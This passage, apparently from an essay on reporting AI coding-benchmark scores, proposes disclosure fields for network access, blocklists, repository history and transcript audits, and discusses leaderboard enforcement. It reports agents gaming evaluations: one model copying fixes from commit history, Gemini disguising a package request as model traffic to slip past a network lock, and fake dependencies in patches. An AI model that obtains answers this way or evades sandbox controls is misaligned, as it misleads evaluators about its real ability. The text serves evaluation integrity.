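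| Search tools and who runs them | Each tool, the search service, and whether it runs outside the sandbox | Assuming that a closed sandbox means no web search |
| Blocklist and its date | The entries or their number, the date, and which tools it covers | Comparing runs that blocked different copies of the answers |
| Repository history | Left in place, cut at a stated date, or replaced by one commit | Crediting a copied fix as a repair |
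| Audit method | Who or what reviewed the transcripts, how many, and how often people agreed | Reading "no leaks reported" as "no leaks" when nobody looked |
| Counting rule | Whether a retrieved answer counts as a pass or a fail, or leads to a discard or a rerun | Mistaking a change of rule for a change in ability |
| Runs affected | Number of runs, and of passes, with a retrieved answer | Leaving readers unable to judge how far leaks could have moved the score |

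A report should state its network rule in addition to the usual details of harness, effort, token budget and number of attempts. It should also state any instruction the agent was given about looking things up, because in the NVIDIA study a few lines in the prompt lowered scores about as much as closing the network.

The network field should describe what the harness enforced, not what the evaluator asked for. In one SWE-Bench Pro V2 run, Gemini disguised a package request as traffic to the model's own address, and Dan and colleagues report that the lock refused it. If a report mentioned only a rule in the prompt, readers would not know whether such requests were blocked.

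If an automated reviewer checked the transcripts, the audit field should include its rate of agreement with people, because automated reviewers vary in quality. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a joint paper with the UK AI Security Institute and other evaluators that explains how to build a reviewer and validate it in repeated rounds. A report that follows this process can give the agreement rate in one sentence.

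The last field lets readers put limits on a score. Suppose that an agent's score is S when retrieved answers count as passes, and that k of its passes on n tasks used one. If blocking the leak changes only those k results, then

S − k/n ≤ score with the leak blocked ≤ S

For example, the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 had a reported score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. According to Wang, Li and colleagues, it copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from fixes in the commit history. That is about 20 points, so its score without copying would be between 61% and 81%, depending on how many of those tasks it could have solved by itself. If it could have solved 68% to 74% of them, as estimates for other models on SWE-Bench Pro suggest, the score would be about 75% or 76%. That figure is a guess based on different models and a different benchmark, but the range of 61% to 81% doesn't depend on it.

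The range depends on the audit. Its lower end would drop if the reviewer missed any lookups, or if blocking the answers also blocked manuals or other legitimate pages.

### The statement filled in for two results

Claude Opus 5's result on SWE-Bench Pro V2 is among the best documented. Anthropic's score of 69.2% for Opus 4.8 on the original SWE-Bench Pro is a useful contrast because Anthropic made both models and the two benchmarks' tasks share an origin.

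| Field | Opus 5 on V2, 99.4% | Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, 69.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark and image version | V2, 642 tasks, with the task files released | Original version; images not stated |
| Network rule | Open for setup and grading; only the model's address while the agent works | Not stated |
| Search tools | Claude Code 2.1.278 with web tools turned off | Not stated |
| Blocklist | Not needed; the allow-list has one address | Not stated |
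| Repository history | No commit with the fix in the images | Not stated |
| Audit method | Patches checked for fake dependencies; transcripts scanned for successful downloads | Screen for memorized answers only |
| Counting rule | The grade from a clean copy counts; no rule given for patches that fail the audit | Not stated |
| Runs affected | At least one fake dependency, which earned no credit; no total for flagged patches | Not stated |

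Even the first column is incomplete. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 are only two tasks apart, so a couple of flagged patches could change the order at the top.

Dan and colleagues are also unclear about how they graded their runs of three open-weight models in three harnesses. They write in the main text that these runs followed the locked protocol, which includes grading in a clean copy, but in the appendix that they graded them once, in the container the agent had used. The scores for one harness are identical to those in the main results table. The two grading methods may have given the same scores, but a filled-in statement for each set of runs would have made clear how those runs were graded.

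The gaps in the second column matter much more, because they make it unclear which scores Anthropic's 69.2% can be compared with. Depending on what access Anthropic left open, the right comparison could be Cursor's sealed score, Cursor's open score or the AWS score with only the history present.

The missing details also make it harder to compare this score with the next model's. Anthropic published 79.2% for Opus 5 on the same benchmark, a gain of 10 points, but a reader can't rule out that Anthropic changed the access conditions between the two tests. AWS measured a similar gain with the network off, so most of it probably came from the model. Most pairs of scores have no such outside check, and Anthropic could supply nearly all the missing details from its own configuration files.

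### When two scores can share a column

Two scores can go in one ranked column if the benchmark version, the network rule while the agent works, the search tools, the repository history and the counting rule all match. The harness may differ if the column ranks whole systems. Dan and colleagues do this well. They define a system as a combination of model, effort setting and harness, and name all three in each row.

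Scores can still be compared despite a known difference in access if the largest possible effect of that difference is smaller than the gap between the scores. Suppose that model A scores 70% in a sealed run and model B scores 80% in an open one. If an audit finds that B passed 5% of the tasks with retrieved answers, B would score between 75% and 80% with the leak blocked, which is still ahead of A. If B passed 15% of the tasks that way, the range is 65% to 80%, and it is unclear which model would score higher. Random variation widens both ranges.

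Access conditions can't be matched exactly on browsing benchmarks. As a reasonable minimum, the runs being compared should use the same search service and blocklist and take place close together in time, though how close is a matter of judgment.

Scores should be in separate rows and not ranked against each other when an access field differs and nobody can bound the effect. The same applies when a field is blank, which should be recorded as "not stated" because treating it as "closed" rewards evaluators for not reporting their access rules. Scores belong in separate tables when the tasks themselves have changed, as they did between SWE-Bench Pro and V2.

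Epoch AI's handling of changed test conditions is a good model. In February 2026 it upgraded its SWE-bench Verified harness, environments and token limits, and scores rose significantly. It gave the new setup a new major version number, reran key models, and now shows only results from the new version in its default graph. It records smaller changes in dated entries, with a note on whether they should affect scores. A change to the network rule or the stored history would also warrant a new major version.

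Claims about a cause or an amount require paired runs, and documentation cannot replace them. Examples are claims that web access added eight points or that an old score would be lower under today's rules. Paired runs are also needed to claim that a model tested in an open run would beat one tested in a sealed run, if the possible ranges of their scores overlap.

### What a leaderboard can enforce

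The simplest measure is to require the eight fields with every submission and leave incomplete submissions unranked. However, Reuel and colleagues note that people have seldom adopted documentation they have to fill in by hand, partly because it repeats work they have already done for model reports.

The harness could generate most of the statement, since it already loads the images, sets the network rule and turns tools on or off. Every Eval Ever, a shared format for run data that feeds Evaluation Cards, has converters for several widely used evaluation programs, so adding access fields to the format would reach many evaluators at once. They would have to write only the audit method, the counting rule and the number of runs affected by hand.

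Submitted fields are the evaluator's own account, which others can check if the transcripts are published. The SWE-bench repository hosts logs for its leaderboard entries, and CAISI points out that this let users assess the effect of the history leak once they knew about it. A single successful download in a transcript can show that a network reported as closed was not. Transcripts are weaker evidence about search tools that run on a provider's servers, unless the harness logs every page the search returned.

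Leaderboard operators have the most control when they rerun the models themselves. NIST has started a similar program, using test data that developers don't see in advance, though PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that it will begin with models that process images and text rather than with agents. But operators can't rerun unreleased models or reproduce private harnesses.

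A cheaper option is a spot check, in which an operator reruns 50 random tasks from each submission under the stated conditions. At the roughly $3 per task that Dan and colleagues paid, each check would cost about $150. If a tenth of the tasks change result by chance, the margin of error is about ±9 points. A check that size would detect a leak on the scale of Composer's 21-point drop but miss one worth five points.

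### Objections

A published blocklist shows where to find the answers. An agent under test can't open those pages, but an agent in someone else's open run could use the list to find them, or the list could end up in training data. CAISI suggests sharing solution files only on request for much the same reason, and evaluators could do the same with blocklists. The public report would then give the list's date, its number of entries and a cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from the list. If two evaluators report the same hash, they almost certainly used the same list, and readers can check this without seeing the list.

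This only partly answers the objection. A hash changes completely if one entry changes, so readers can't use it to tell whether two lists are nearly identical. They also can't judge the quality of a list they haven't seen. For coding benchmarks, an allow-list avoids the problem because it names only harmless addresses.

Cost is a more practical complaint. Dan and colleagues spent an average of $2.90 per task on model use in their Claude Code runs. At that price, one run of all 642 tasks costs about $1,900, one run under each condition costs about $3,700, and five under each cost almost $19,000. A frontier developer can easily afford this, but a university group testing ten models may not be able to.

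Evaluators can save money by pairing only part of the benchmark. With 200 random tasks, a pair of runs would cost about $1,200 and have a margin of about ±4.4 points, if the results of a tenth of the tasks again change by chance. That margin is small enough to detect the 14-point effect that Cursor found for Opus 4.8, but not the three or four points that leftover history added for some models in AWS's tests. Sometimes evaluators have already done the second run. Dan and colleagues also ran Opus 5 with the network open, but their paper doesn't give that run's score beside the 99.4%.

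Evaluators cannot fully document or control search that runs on a provider's servers. They can name the service and the date, save the addresses and text it returned, and turn search off for coding tasks. They still won't know which pages the provider had indexed, how it ranked them, or whether it changed the ranking during a test.

Evaluators can partly correct for this by rerunning an older model with the same search service whenever they test a new model. If the older model's score has risen by three points since last year, changes to the web or the search engine have probably made the questions easier. But a stronger model may benefit more or less from the same changes, so subtracting three points from the new model's score is only a rough correction. Using a fixed document collection solves the problem completely, but the benchmark then no longer tests search on the live web.

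Disclosing test conditions doesn't make scores from different conditions comparable, and a leaderboard could mislead readers if they took a complete statement of the conditions as a sign that a score was comparable. The statement can show which scores to keep apart and, if it gives the number of affected runs, how large the difference could be. To get comparable scores, somebody has to run both models under the same conditions. Once a provider has withdrawn a model, nobody outside the company can do that, so the model's old score has to stay in a separate row.
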